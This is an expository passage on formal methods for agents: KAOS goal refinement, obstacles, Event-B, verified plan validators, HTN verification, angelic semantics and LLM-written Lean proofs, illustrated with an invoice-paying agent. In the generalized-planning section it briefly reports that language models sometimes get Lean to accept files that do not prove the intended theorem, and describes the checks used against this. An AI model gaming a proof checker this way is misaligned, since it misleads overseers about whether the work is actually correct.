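KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is a method for finding such gaps, developed by van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain. The developer draws the goals as a graph. Asking *how* a goal could come about leads down to subgoals, and asking *why* somebody wants it leads up to more general goals. An AND-decomposition lists subgoals that must all hold, and an OR-decomposition lists alternatives, such as sending orders to the bank or letting suppliers collect the money by direct debit.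 The developer stops when each remaining subgoal can be the responsibility of a single agent, which in KAOS means anything that acts, including people, devices and banks. A final subgoal is a requirement if the new software is responsible for it and an expectation if any other agent is.

### Splitting 30 days

KAOS states goals in temporal logic. ◇*P* means that *P* holds now or at some later time, ◇≤30 *P* that it does so within 30 days, and *C* ⇒ *T* that *T* holds at every moment when *C* does. Leaving aside "exactly once" for now, the invoice goal is

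*G*: Approved ⇒ ◇≤30 Settled

where "settled" means that the money is in the supplier's account. One decomposition is:

- *G*₁: Approved ⇒ ◇≤10 Scheduled
- *G*₂: Scheduled ⇒ ◇≤15 Submitted
- *G*₃: Submitted ⇒ ◇≤5 Settled

Suppose a manager approves an invoice on day 0. If the subgoals hold, the agent schedules it by day 10 (*G*₁) and submits the order by day 25 (*G*₂), and the supplier has the money by day 30 (*G*₃).

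If the bank needs up to 7 days, the total is 32 days and the proof fails. The counterexample is an invoice approved on day 0, scheduled on day 10, submitted on day 25 and settled on day 32. It satisfies all three subgoals but not the goal. The subgoals therefore allow a late payment, though they don't make one certain. An agent that submits every order by day 2 still gets the money there by day 9. Shortening the 15 days to 13 repairs the proof.

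The general rule appears in a definition by van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*. Given domain knowledge *Dom*, which plays the role of *K* in the earlier sections, subgoals *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ correctly refine *G* if they meet three conditions:

- *completeness*: {*G*₁, …, *G*ₙ, *Dom*} ⊨ *G*;
- *consistency*: {*G*₁, …, *G*ₙ, *Dom*} ⊭ false;
- *minimality*: if any one subgoal is left out, the others and *Dom* no longer entail *G*.

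The symbol ⊨ means that every history of the world that satisfies the left side also satisfies the right. Completeness is therefore the subset relation again, but between sets of whole histories, so it covers liveness as well as safety. It also composes, so if *G*₂ has a correct decomposition of its own, the parts of that decomposition can replace *G*₂ and the argument for *G* still holds.

Consistency is a weak condition because it requires only one history in which everything holds. Suppose the agent may not submit an order until the treasurer signs it, and the treasurer always signs on the 20th day after scheduling. No scheduled invoice can then meet the 15-day limit. Yet the set is formally consistent, because every condition holds in a history where managers never approve an invoice. To expose the conflict, the developer has to add to *Dom* that managers approve at least one invoice.

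The proof can be valid even if the set of subgoals isn't minimal. If someone adds the subgoal that the agent emails the supplier after each order, *G* still follows, but it would also follow without that subgoal. Either the email serves another goal, which belongs in the graph, or the agent has no reason to send it.

### Patterns with ready-made proofs

The chain from approval to settlement uses the milestone pattern twice. In its basic form, *C* ⇒ ◇*M* and *M* ⇒ ◇*T* imply *C* ⇒ ◇*T*. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) introduced a catalogue of such patterns. A logician proves each pattern once, with a theorem prover if necessary, and developers then get a proof for their own goals by filling in *C*, *M* and *T*.

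The case-driven pattern is less obvious. It derives *C* ⇒ ◇*T* from three subgoals:

- *C* ⇒ ◇*D*
- *C* ∧ *D* ⇒ ◇*T*
- *C* ⇒ *C* W *T*

The last formula means that once *C* is true, it stays true unless *T* happens. Whenever *C* holds, the first subgoal guarantees that *D* will eventually hold. If *T* has happened by then, the goal is met. Otherwise *C* still holds along with *D*, so the second subgoal guarantees *T*.

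For the invoice agent, let *C* be "approved", *D* "the account holds enough money" and *T* "submitted". A developer would probably think of the first two subgoals, that the account will hold enough money at some point and that the agent will submit an approved invoice when it does. The third, that the invoice stays approved while the agent waits for funds, is easy to miss. If a manager withdraws the approval during that time, the agent correctly submits nothing, and the goal that every approved invoice leads to an order is false. The company can forbid withdrawals or weaken the goal to allow for them.

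In van Lamsweerde's example, the goal is for a train to move on to the next block of track. The draft subgoals are that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that the train moves on when it does. Comparing the draft with the pattern reveals a missing subgoal, that the train waits on its block until the signal changes. The tool FAUST finds the same gap by searching for a history in which the subgoals hold but the goal fails, and it returns one in which the train goes back to the previous block. FAUST searches only histories up to a chosen length, with a fixed set of trains, so it can show that a decomposition is wrong but cannot prove it right. A general theorem prover doesn't have this limit, but van Lamsweerde points out that it needs an expert user and gives little help when a proof fails.

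### Which subgoals an agent can take on

A correct decomposition may still assign an agent a subgoal it cannot achieve. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* describes each agent by the variables it can monitor and those it can control, with at most one agent controlling each variable. A goal is *realizable* by an agent if the agent can set the variables it controls, based only on what it has observed so far, in a way that produces exactly the histories the goal allows.

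The word "exactly" rules out behaviour that is more restrictive than the goal. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's example, a controller should switch on a mine's pump when the water is high, but it can't observe the water level. It could satisfy the goal by never switching the pump off, but they reject this as too restrictive. By the same reasoning, an agent that can't see which invoices are in dispute should not be responsible for "never pay a disputed invoice", even though it could comply by paying nobody.

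They prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent exactly when at least one of five conditions holds. The examples in this table are for the invoice agent.

| Condition | Example of an unrealizable goal |
|---|---|
| The agent can't monitor something the goal depends on | Pay within 10 days of delivery, without access to the warehouse records |
| The agent can't control something the goal constrains | Get the money into the supplier's account within 5 days of submission |
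| The goal depends on the future | Pay foreign suppliers the day before the exchange rate gets worse |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | Put the account number from the invoice on every order, when some invoices have none |
| The goal has no time limit | Submit every approved invoice eventually |

The last row shows the liveness problem again. The agent can put off the job every day without ever breaking the rule, unless the rule sets a deadline.

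When an agent can't monitor a condition, the usual remedy is to have it monitor a substitute and add a separate subgoal that the substitute is accurate. Letier and van Lamsweerde start from the goal that a plane's reverse thrust is available when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't observe this movement directly, but it receives pulses from a wheel sensor. The decomposition therefore includes the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway, and a subgoal for the sensor to send pulses exactly when the wheels turn. Letier and van Lamsweerde note that the assumption is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway without its wheels turning.

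The invoice agent has a similar problem with *G*₁. It can't observe a manager's decision, only the entry in the company's records. If an entry takes up to 1 day to appear, *G*₁ splits into 1 day for the entry and 9 for the agent:

| Subgoal | Days | Who controls the outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice appears in the records | 1 | Finance staff | Expectation |
| The agent schedules it | 9 | Agent | Requirement |
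| The agent submits the order | 15 | Agent | Requirement |
| The supplier has the money | 5 | Bank | Expectation |

A proof about the agent's plan can therefore show at most that the agent submits every order within 24 days of the entry. Meeting the 30-day limit also depends on the staff and the bank.

### From subgoals to actions

The next step, which KAOS calls operationalization, turns each requirement into conditions on actions. A required precondition limits when an agent *may* act, and a trigger sets when it *must* act. Together, the conditions must entail the requirement without being stricter than it. In van Lamsweerde's train example, the controller may open the doors only if the train is at a platform and its measured speed is zero. The controller must open them when the train has just stopped.

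Whenever a trigger applies, the preconditions must therefore hold too, or the agent would have to do something it is not allowed to do. The train example satisfies this rule only if trains never stop between stations. A train that halts at a red signal in a tunnel has just stopped, but it is not at a platform.

The invoice agent could run into the same problem. The trigger for submitting an order is that the 15 days are about to run out, and the preconditions are that the invoice is approved and no earlier order exists. If the company adds the precondition that the account must cover the payment, the agent will be both obliged and forbidden to act if the account is empty as the deadline nears. The company has to resolve this outside the agent, either by deciding whether it would rather pay late or overdraw the account, or by making somebody responsible for topping up the account in time.

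### Searching for obstacles

The first version of a goal model usually assumes that everyone does their job. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier call such goals too ideal and give the example of a journal that expects every review back within four weeks. They propose searching for *obstacles*, conditions that would defeat a goal. An obstacle *O* to a goal *G* must satisfy {*O*, *Dom*} ⊨ ¬*G*, where *Dom* is the domain knowledge. *O* must also be consistent with *Dom*, and the environment must be able to bring it about.

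To find obstacles, the developer negates a goal and works backwards. The negation of *G*₃ is that the agent submits an order and five days later the supplier still has no money. Suppose *Dom* states that the bank settles an order only if the company's account covers it, the supplier's account is open, and the account number is right. Each condition could be false, which gives three obstacles. The developer can then weaken the goal, replace it, give it to a different agent, or add a goal that limits the damage. For a train driver who might miss a stop signal, van Lamsweerde adds the goal of regularly checking that the driver is responsive. For the invoices, the company could have the agent confirm account numbers when it schedules payments, while there is still time to correct them.

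A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs: {¬*O*₁, …, ¬*O*ₙ, *Dom*} ⊨ *G*. A machine can check whether the set is complete, but only relative to *Dom*. If *Dom* includes the assumption that the bank is open every day, the search will never produce a public holiday as an obstacle.

An obstacle to a subgoal does not always defeat the parent goal. A bank that takes 7 days violates *G*₃, but if the agent submitted the order on day 3, the supplier still has the money on day 10. The subgoals are sufficient but not necessary for the goal, so the developer should check whether each obstacle defeats the parent goal before spending money on it.

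### Connecting goal trees to Event-B

KAOS produces a list of conditions on actions, which is roughly what an Event-B model starts from. But ordinary Event-B events have only guards, which allow an event to occur but don't require it to. In *From Goal-Oriented Requirements to Event-B Specifications*, Aziz, Arenas and colleagues therefore add events with triggers. Once its trigger becomes true, such an event must occur within a set number of steps unless the trigger becomes false first. A goal of the form *C* ⇒ ◇≤*d* *S* then translates directly into an event with trigger *C*, limit *d* and effect *S*.

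Their case study is the control system for a mine sump, with four requirements and five variables. A pump keeps the water between two levels, but if methane appears, the pump must stop and an alarm bell must ring in the next step. Event-B's Rodin tool proved the five obligations for the invariants, and the ProB model checker confirmed the four requirements. These results show that the machine meets the requirements, but whether the requirements keep the mine safe depends on the goal tree and its assumptions.

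The printed machine also shows that a successful check can mean little. Its event for the water rising from normal to high sets the variable for *low* water to true. No event sets the variable for high water to true, so the requirement to start the pump at high water is never triggered and holds trivially. This may be a misprint, but detecting it would take a further check that high water can occur, because neither the invariants nor the four requirements would expose it.

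Each event in this translation lasts one time unit, so an agent that submits 100 orders in a morning uses 100 units. Expressing a limit in days still requires a clock in the model.

*An Event-B formalization of KAOS goal refinement patterns* expresses the goals themselves in Event-B instead of translating the finished requirements. It builds the model step by step, following the KAOS patterns. The aim is to use one language and one set of tools from the top of the goal tree down to the design.

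### Trees that generate proof obligations

*Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) describes trees that contain both an agent's goals and its actions. Each goal has a condition that defines success, and an operator determines how its subgoals combine, for example in sequence or by repetition. Most leaves are actions. Each operator has a template for proof obligations, and Mermet and colleagues prove that meeting these obligations is enough for the tree to achieve its goal.

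Mermet, Simon and colleagues, in *Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS*, illustrate the sequence operator with a goal that changes a number *x* to 2*x* + 2. The subgoals are to add 1 and then to double. Writing *x*ₜ for the value in between and *x′* for the final one, the obligation is

*x*ₜ = *x* + 1 and *x′* = 2*x*ₜ ⇒ *x′* = 2*x* + 2.

The proof may use the value of *x* between subgoals because *x* belongs to this agent alone. Facts about shared variables don't carry over from one subgoal to the next, since another process may change them. Suppose the invoice agent sees 5,000 euros in the account and then submits an order for 4,000. If the payroll system withdraws 3,000 between those two steps, the account no longer covers the order. The trees have an operator that locks a shared variable during a sequence, but the company can use it only if the bank can reserve money.

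If an action in these trees fails, a separate guarantee describes what is still true. For submitting an order, the guarantee has to be that the money may or may not have moved, and the rest of the tree must handle both cases. A developer might instead write "no money has moved", but this is false when only the confirmation gets lost, as in the retry example.

The case study has two robots on Mars. One searches a grid for garbage and carries each piece to the other, which burns it. The searching robot's tree has 30 nodes, or 13 without the details of its movements. Mermet and colleagues prove that the robots clean a grid of any size with any amount of garbage, provided each cell holds at most one piece. The proof assumes that the robot's arm succeeds by the third attempt and that each action happens as a single step. An earlier study of the same scenario by Bordini and colleagues used a model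 checker and covered 5-by-5 grids with two pieces of garbage. A failed proof also revealed a fault in an early design, in which the second robot might still have been holding one piece when it had to pick up the next.

The first robot may have to wait for the second to clear its cell before dropping another piece. KAOS would record clearing the cell as another agent's responsibility. Mermet and colleagues instead prove from the second robot's tree that it always clears the cell when the first is waiting. They can do this because they designed both robots, whereas the developer of the invoice agent has no such tree for the bank.

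### Keeping a goal when agents fail

If several agents share a goal, one can take over when another breaks down. *Development of Fault Tolerant MAS with Cooperative Error Recovery by Refinement* (Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2012) uses Event-B to develop a system of cleaning robots controlled by base stations. A territory is clean exactly when all its zones are, and a zone is clean exactly when all its sectors are. These two statements are the gluing invariants of the first two refinement steps. Four more steps add the robots and stations, the messages between stations, the failures and the rules for taking over work. Rodin proved about 80% of the more than 230 proof obligations automatically, and the rest needed interactive proof. The proof holds for any number of robots and sectors.

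The termination argument uses the number of dirty sectors plus the number of robots attached to a station. With 100 sectors and 5 robots, the sum starts at 105, and each cleaned sector or detected robot failure reduces it by at least 1, so these events can't go on forever. Proving that the territory ends up clean also requires showing that the robots don't get stuck and that the stations don't keep reassigning robots forever.

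Pereverzeva and colleagues assume that no messages get lost and that the stations detect every failure. Their most important assumption is that the last working robot and the last working station never fail. For robots, the model enforces this with a guard that allows the failure event only while at least two robots are active. Rodin accepts this guard, like the one on lost messages, whether or not it is true of real robots. Pereverzeva and colleagues argue that the assumption usually holds in systems with many similar robots and propose to test it with a probabilistic model. They also assume that a sector, once cleaned, stays clean. The equivalent assumption for invoices, that a settled payment stays settled, would be false if a bank could return the money a week later.

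### Goals that hold to a degree

All of these proofs require a goal that is either met or not. Many goals have no clear line between success and failure, so there is nothing for the subgoals to entail. KAOS calls these soft goals, and "pay suppliers quickly" is an example. Even a goal with a clear line may be unrealistic to meet every time. British standards for ambulances required arrival within 14 minutes in 95% of cases.

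A common approach is to score each subgoal, say 0.7 for speed and 0.5 for accuracy, and take a weighted average. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, object that nobody can test such a score, even after the system is running, because it does not measure anything in the world. They instead attach measurable quantities to goals, such as the time until an ambulance arrives, and calculate how those quantities combine. For the milestone pattern, the total delay is the sum of the subgoals' delays, and the goal fails if either subgoal fails.

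Suppose the company wants 95% of its invoices settled within 30 days. The agent submits 80% of payment orders on day 20 and the rest on day 25. The bank takes 3 days for 90% of orders and 7 days for the rest. A payment is late only if both the agent and the bank are slow, since 25 + 7 = 32. If the two delays are independent, this happens to 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of invoices, and the company meets its target. But if the delays coincide, perhaps because of the Christmas holidays, up to 10% of invoices can be late, even though the agent and the bank are each slow just as often as before.

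Letier and van Lamsweerde's method requires the lowest-level quantities to be independent, and they instruct developers to keep splitting quantities until independence is plausible. Doing so exposed a fault in their design for a mine pump. The same sensor detected the high water level that should start the pump and the dangerous level that should set off the alarm if the pump failed, so one broken sensor would have disabled both the pump and the alarm.

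Letier and van Lamsweerde also applied the method to the London Ambulance Service, comparing a paper-based system with two automated ones. The model predicted arrival within 14 minutes for 84% of incidents with paper, 93% with automated call-taking and allocation, and 95% with automated mobilization as well. When they raised the rates of three kinds of error in the last system to between 5% and 10%, the prediction dropped to 90%. The inputs were plausible but invented, and they present the results as a way to compare designs rather than as forecasts. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, later extended this work to the probabilities of obstacles.

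Somebody still has to choose what to measure. The ambulance service could have aimed for the lowest average response time instead, and a different design might then have ranked first. A company that turns "treat suppliers fairly" into "settle 95% of invoices within 30 days" could meet its target every month while always paying the same few small suppliers late.

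## Proofs about abstract plans and agent programs

A goal tree ends with conditions on what an agent may and must do. Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for actions to meet such conditions. A planner takes a formal description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. Each action has a contract stating what must be true before it and what will be true after it, so a computer can check the plan.

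### Checking a finished plan

Most planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A state is the set of true facts, and any fact not in the set counts as false. An action has a precondition and lists of facts to delete and add. A program called a validator checks a plan by simulating it. At each step, it tests the action's precondition, then deletes and adds the listed facts. The plan is valid if every precondition is met and the goal holds at the end.

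Suppose the company's account covers one invoice at a time. Pay(7) requires the facts *approved*(7) and *funds*, deletes *funds* and adds *paid*(7), and Pay(8) works the same way. The plan Pay(7), Pay(8) fails at the second step because the first step deleted *funds*. If the treasurer tops up the account in between, which adds *funds* again, the plan is valid. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length, so even a plan with thousands of steps is quick to check.

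Plan validators can themselves have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL, the best-known validator, accepts some incorrect plans and crashes on some correct ones. INVAL, a slower program meant to follow the definition of PDDL closely, never finishes on some correct inputs. Abdulaziz and Lammich defined a valid plan in Isabelle in 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, although the programs support different features. Their definition uses mathematical sets, which a computer cannot run directly, so they refined it into efficient code and proved that the code accepts exactly the plans the definition allows. This validator is about as fast as VAL.

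A person still has to judge whether those 50 lines describe PDDL correctly. To make mistakes less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved theorems that should hold if the description is correct, for example that a well-formed plan never leads to an ill-formed state. They left out one feature of PDDL's type system because its meaning is unclear and existing validators seem to interpret it differently.

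This basic form of PDDL has no clock, so it can't express a 30-day limit. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller) presents a verified validator for plans with timing.

If a planner reports that no plan exists, simulation can't check the claim because there is no plan to simulate. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, used a verified method to test a leading unverified planner and found that it sometimes wrongly reports that a problem has no solution of a certain length. One remedy is for the planner to output a certificate that a small independent program can check. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends this verified checking to problems with timing.

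All these checks assume the action model is correct. In the model above, Pay(7) always makes *paid*(7) true, so the checks don't cover the bank refusing the order unless somebody adds that case to the model.

### Checking that a plan follows a procedure

A plan may need to follow a procedure as well as reach its goal. Suppose the company requires two managers to sign before the agent pays a large invoice. A plan that collects only one signature could still pay the supplier, but it would break the procedure.

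Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning can express such procedures. The planner starts with compound tasks, such as "settle the invoice", and replaces each with smaller tasks according to a list of permitted methods, until only actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of leaving the house, which an agent can do by the stairs or the elevator. Verifying a hierarchical plan means checking whether the methods could have produced a given sequence of actions.

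Verifying an HTN plan is much harder than simulating it. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that the problem is NP-complete, even for very simple hierarchies and even if the action sequence is already known to be executable. Anyone who has the right decomposition can check it quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that the problem stays NP-complete in a severely restricted special case.

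Verification is difficult because steps from different tasks may interleave. If ten tasks each include an email to the same manager, the plan contains ten emails, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match emails to tasks. When every method fixes the complete order of its steps, verification takes only polynomial time. It is also easy if the planner records which task each action belongs to, because the verifier then doesn't need to search for the decomposition. An agent that must follow company procedures should therefore keep this record.

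### When an abstract plan has a working expansion

An agent often has to commit to an abstract plan before it works out the details. In standard HTN planning, a compound task is just a name, so nothing can be proved about a plan made of such tasks until the planner expands them. *More than a Name*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, examines versions that give compound tasks preconditions and effects, with rules that relate these to the plans in the methods. The preconditions and effects are again a contract. The refinement calculus requires every implementation to meet its contract, but a planner chooses the expansion itself and usually needs only one that works.

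In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) investigate when an abstract plan is sure to have a working expansion. They consider hierarchies that create abstract actions by dropping preconditions. In one of their examples, a robot has to go from one room to another and leave the door between them closed. The abstract plan has one step, going through the door, and ignores whether the door is open. To make the plan concrete, the planner adds steps to open the door beforehand and close it afterwards.

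A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a problem has a concrete solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution without unnecessary steps into a concrete one by inserting steps that don't change the more abstract facts. Suppose the two rooms also share a second door, which is locked, and the robot has no key. The problem is still solvable, but the abstract plan that uses the locked door can't be expanded into a working concrete plan, so the hierarchy lacks the property. In such a hierarchy, proving that an abstract plan reaches the goal doesn't prove that any concrete version of it does.

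Bacchus and Yang's longer paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, contains a test for the property. For each pair of actions that could be consecutive in an abstract plan, a program searches for a short sequence of lower-level steps that supplies any conditions the second action still requires. A hierarchy that passes has the property, but one that fails may have it too, because a longer sequence might work. Bacchus and Yang acknowledge that the property is "not often met in practice".

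Without it, the planner may have to try many abstract plans. Bacchus and Yang (1992) calculated in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* that abstraction still speeds up the search considerably if the probability that an abstract plan is refinable is either very low or very high. At intermediate probabilities it may not help, because many plans can be refined through several levels of detail before they fail.

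### Angelic semantics and the choices of others

The downward refinement property is a condition on a whole hierarchy. In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a way to get the same guarantee for individual plans. They describe an abstract action by the set of states the agent could reach with some expansion of it. Finding the exact set often takes too much computation, so the planner uses two approximations, one that contains only reachable states and one that contains every reachable state but may also contain others.

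For example, an abstract action Deliver might have {A} as the set of depots it can surely reach and {A, B} as the set of all depots it could possibly reach.

| Goal | Surely reachable? | Possibly reachable? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van at A | yes | yes | Certain: some expansion gets there |
| Van at B | no | yes | Undecided: the planner has to examine the expansions |
| Van at C | no | no | Impossible: the planner can discard the plan |

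For a plan with several abstract actions, the planner applies each action's description to every state in the set produced by the previous action. If a second action, Return, can surely get the van from A to the warehouse, then Deliver followed by Return can surely end at the warehouse. The planner can then commit to this plan and work backwards. It selects A as the intermediate state, looks for an expansion of Return that starts at A, and then looks for an expansion of Deliver that ends at A. If the descriptions are correct, both searches must succeed, and each is smaller than a search for the whole plan.

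Marthi and colleagues call the semantics *angelic* because it assumes that whoever makes the choices wants the plan to succeed. This is true of the agent's choices, but the environment also affects the outcome. Suppose the only road north leads to depot A when a bridge is open and to depot B when it is closed. A van that takes this road could end up at either depot, so the driver can guarantee only the goal "at A or B". If the developer models the state of the bridge as the agent's choice, the planner will wrongly classify both "at A" and "at B" as certain.

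When both sides make choices, the plan needs a stronger condition:

there is a choice *c* for the agent such that, for every response *e* of the environment, the outcome of *c* and *e* satisfies the goal.

If a southern road always leads to A, taking it satisfies this condition for the goal A. The order of the choices also matters. If the southern road instead leads to A only when the bridge is closed, neither road always leads there, but a driver who can see the bridge before choosing can always reach A. For the invoice agent, the environment likewise determines whether a message gets lost.

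### Abstraction with incomplete information

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, prove a similar result in a more expressive logic. In the situation calculus, a situation is a history of actions, and a theory may leave some facts about the world unspecified. Their refinement mapping runs in the opposite direction from Abadi and Lamport's. It maps each abstract action to a program of detailed actions, and each abstract fact to a detailed condition.

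In their example, a shipment must go from a warehouse to a café. The abstract actions are taking a route and delivering. Taking a route expands into driving along two roads with a particular stop between them, and delivering expands into unloading and getting a signature. The abstract fact "delivered" corresponds to "unloaded and signed for". Only the detailed theory includes road closures.

The abstract theory is a *sound abstraction* if every possible world of the detailed theory matches a possible world of the abstract theory. Two worlds match if the same abstract facts hold and the same abstract actions are possible in both at every step. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if a sound abstract theory implies that a plan is executable and achieves a goal, the detailed theory implies that some expansion of the plan is executable and achieves the translated goal. The agent can also expand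 the actions one at a time without backtracking. In the example, a three-step abstract plan (route A, route C, deliver) becomes four roads, an unloading and a signature.

The expansion may depend on facts that the detailed theory leaves open. If either of two roads might be closed, but not both, an expansion exists in each case, but no single sequence of actions works in both. The theorem doesn't ensure that the agent can find out which road is open. When the detailed theory describes the world completely, one fixed sequence is enough.

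To prove an abstraction sound, the developer must show that the abstract facts hold at the start. They must also show that, after any expanded sequence, each abstract action is possible exactly when its program can run to completion, and that the program has the stated effects. In the shipment example, the signature requires only that someone has unloaded the goods. Neither theory covers the possibility that the café owner is out or refuses to sign.

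### Programs that solve every problem in a domain

*Generalized planning* is the task of finding a program that takes any problem in a domain, such as any month's invoices at a company, and returns a plan for it. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol write such programs in Lean, along with proofs that they solve every valid problem.

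In a domain called Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts. Spanners lie along the way, and each works only once. The strategy is to pick up every spanner and then use a different one for each nut. The theorem to prove has the same form in every domain:

for every initial state *s* and goal *g* that satisfy the validity constraints, each action in solve(*s*, *g*) is applicable when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies *g*.

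Here, `solve` is the program the language model wrote. The theorem covers problems with any number of nuts and any length of path.

Stein and colleagues tried 13 standard domains and obtained proofs for 12. They first asked the model for each proof as a whole. For six domains it replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go, so they had it write a sketch and then prove and repair the lemmas one by one.

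| Method | Domains | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | Delivery, Ferry, Grippers, Heavy, Hiking, Logistics, Satellite | 2 to 4 | 9 to 27 minutes |
| Lemma by lemma | Blocksworld, Goldminer, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 11 to 45 | 25 to 54 minutes |
| No proof found | Transport | – | – |

The Transport program solved every problem in the easy and medium tests from a 2023 planning competition, so it may well be complete. Earlier automatic proofs relied on sound abstractions and had covered only simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle. An earlier study had already shown by hand that Python programs for every domain except Rovers were complete. The new work therefore mostly automates proofs for domains where people already knew a general strategy existed.

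People supplied several things:

- constraints that define a valid problem, for example that there are at least as many spanners as nuts and that the path has no loops;
- invariants, for example that every nut is either loose or tightened, which the model then had to prove that each action preserves;
- a strategy in pseudocode for each domain, taken from the earlier study and revised where necessary;
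- six small problems per domain for debugging the programs.

They also chose the domains, leaving out four of the 17 in the earlier study. They excluded one because it closely resembles another, one because language models struggle to find a general plan for it, and two because it is hard to specify which problems are solvable.

How useful the theorem is depends on its constraints. Without the constraint on the number of spanners, some problems would have no solution and the theorem would be false. Constraints that are too strict make the proof easier but exclude problems that users may have. If the constraints contradict each other, no problem satisfies them and the theorem is trivially true.

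Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a file that doesn't prove the intended theorem. Stein and colleagues therefore required the exact theorem statement, rejected new notation and extra axioms, and rechecked the finished file from scratch with a separate checker. An ordinary Python program translates PDDL to Lean and must be trusted to do so correctly.

In all these domains, only the agent acts, and each action has one known result, so the program can list every action in advance. The invoice agent can't plan this way because its next step depends on whether the bank replies.

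### Agents that act on beliefs

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages are an established way to program agents that react to events. The agent stores *beliefs* (facts it has received or inferred), goals, and *intentions* (plans it has adopted). Rules determine which plan it adopts given its beliefs.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed a model checker for such agents, which they describe in "Model Checking Agent Programming Languages" (2012). The tool explores every possible run of the agent program and checks properties that may refer to beliefs, goals and actions. When they verify the software that makes decisions in an autonomous vehicle, they replace the physical world with a stand-in that can send the agent any combination of inputs at any time. The checks can be slow, because ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations per step, but the result doesn't depend on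 a model of how the world behaves. In a 2017 study of vehicles that drive in a platoon, they checked, among other properties, that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the platoon's leader has agreed.

Refining autonomous agents takes more care than refining ordinary programs. In *A Refinement Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Li and Smith developed a theory of refinement for agents with a ranked list of goals. The agent pursues the first goal while it can still achieve it, and otherwise moves on to the next. If no goal is achievable, it may do anything it is capable of. Adding a goal to the end of the list is always a refinement, because it restricts the agent's behavior only when the earlier goals cannot be achieved.

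However, giving two agents the same goal can break a refinement between them. Suppose agent *M*₁ can either pay an invoice or ignore it, while *M*₂ can only ignore it. *M*₂ refines *M*₁ because *M*₁ can do everything *M*₂ can. If both are then given the goal of paying the invoice, *M*₁ has to pay, because it can. *M*₂ can't achieve the goal, so the theory still allows it to ignore the invoice. *M*₁ is no longer allowed to do that, so *M*₂ no longer refines *M*₁.

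Li and Smith therefore add a proof obligation that rules out *M*₂. If the refined agent reaches a point where none of its choices could lead to the goal, then at the corresponding point the abstract agent must also have no choice that could lead to it.

Even so, the obligation doesn't guarantee that the agent achieves the goal. Li and Smith accept a choice if it could lead to the goal in a cooperative environment, and they point out that the agent's beliefs about the environment may be false. If the van's goal is to reach A, taking the northern road would be acceptable because the bridge might be open.

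A proof about what an agent does given its beliefs is weaker than a proof about the world, and the invoice agent shows what is missing. Suppose a model checker establishes that

(1) the agent sends an order for an invoice only if it does not believe that the invoice is paid.

The company wants to know that

(2) the agent sends an order for an invoice only if the invoice is not paid.

To get from (1) to (2), one needs the assumption that

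(3) whenever an invoice is paid, the agent believes that it is paid.

A lost confirmation makes (3) false. The agent may then pay twice, although it has followed its program exactly and (1) is still true.

Guaranteeing that the invoice gets paid requires the opposite assumption, that whenever the agent believes an invoice is paid, it is. An agent that takes "order received" to mean "paid" will stop before the invoice is paid. A proof that each action would achieve the goal if the agent's beliefs were true does not rule out this error.

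The accuracy of the agent's beliefs is a domain assumption, like the one about the plane's wheels in the KAOS example. Someone has to justify it by examining the sensors, the messages and the bank. Property (1) is still useful because the developer can prove it without a model of the bank. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the company knows to look for a missing or false belief rather than a fault in the rule that uses it.

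## Case reports from railways, kernels and cloud services

Researchers chose most of the examples described so far and could pick ones that suited their methods. Several organizations have also used refinement on software that has to work every day. Their reports show what kind of statement they used as the top-level specification, how close the proof came to the running machine, and what happened once the system was in use.

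### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Métro is the best-known industrial case. It opened on 15 October 1998 as the first fully automatic line in the network, and according to RATP's *Metro line 14* it now carries nearly 820,000 passengers on a weekday.

RATP, the company that runs the Métro, had turned to formal methods because of an earlier system, SACEM, which protects trains on the suburban line RER A. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that people began to worry about SACEM's software after more than 60,000 lines of code had been written. Working with Jean-Raymond Abrial, engineers modelled the finished code in the specification language Z. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989. RATP and its partners then helped turn Abrial's next method, B, into an industrial tool.

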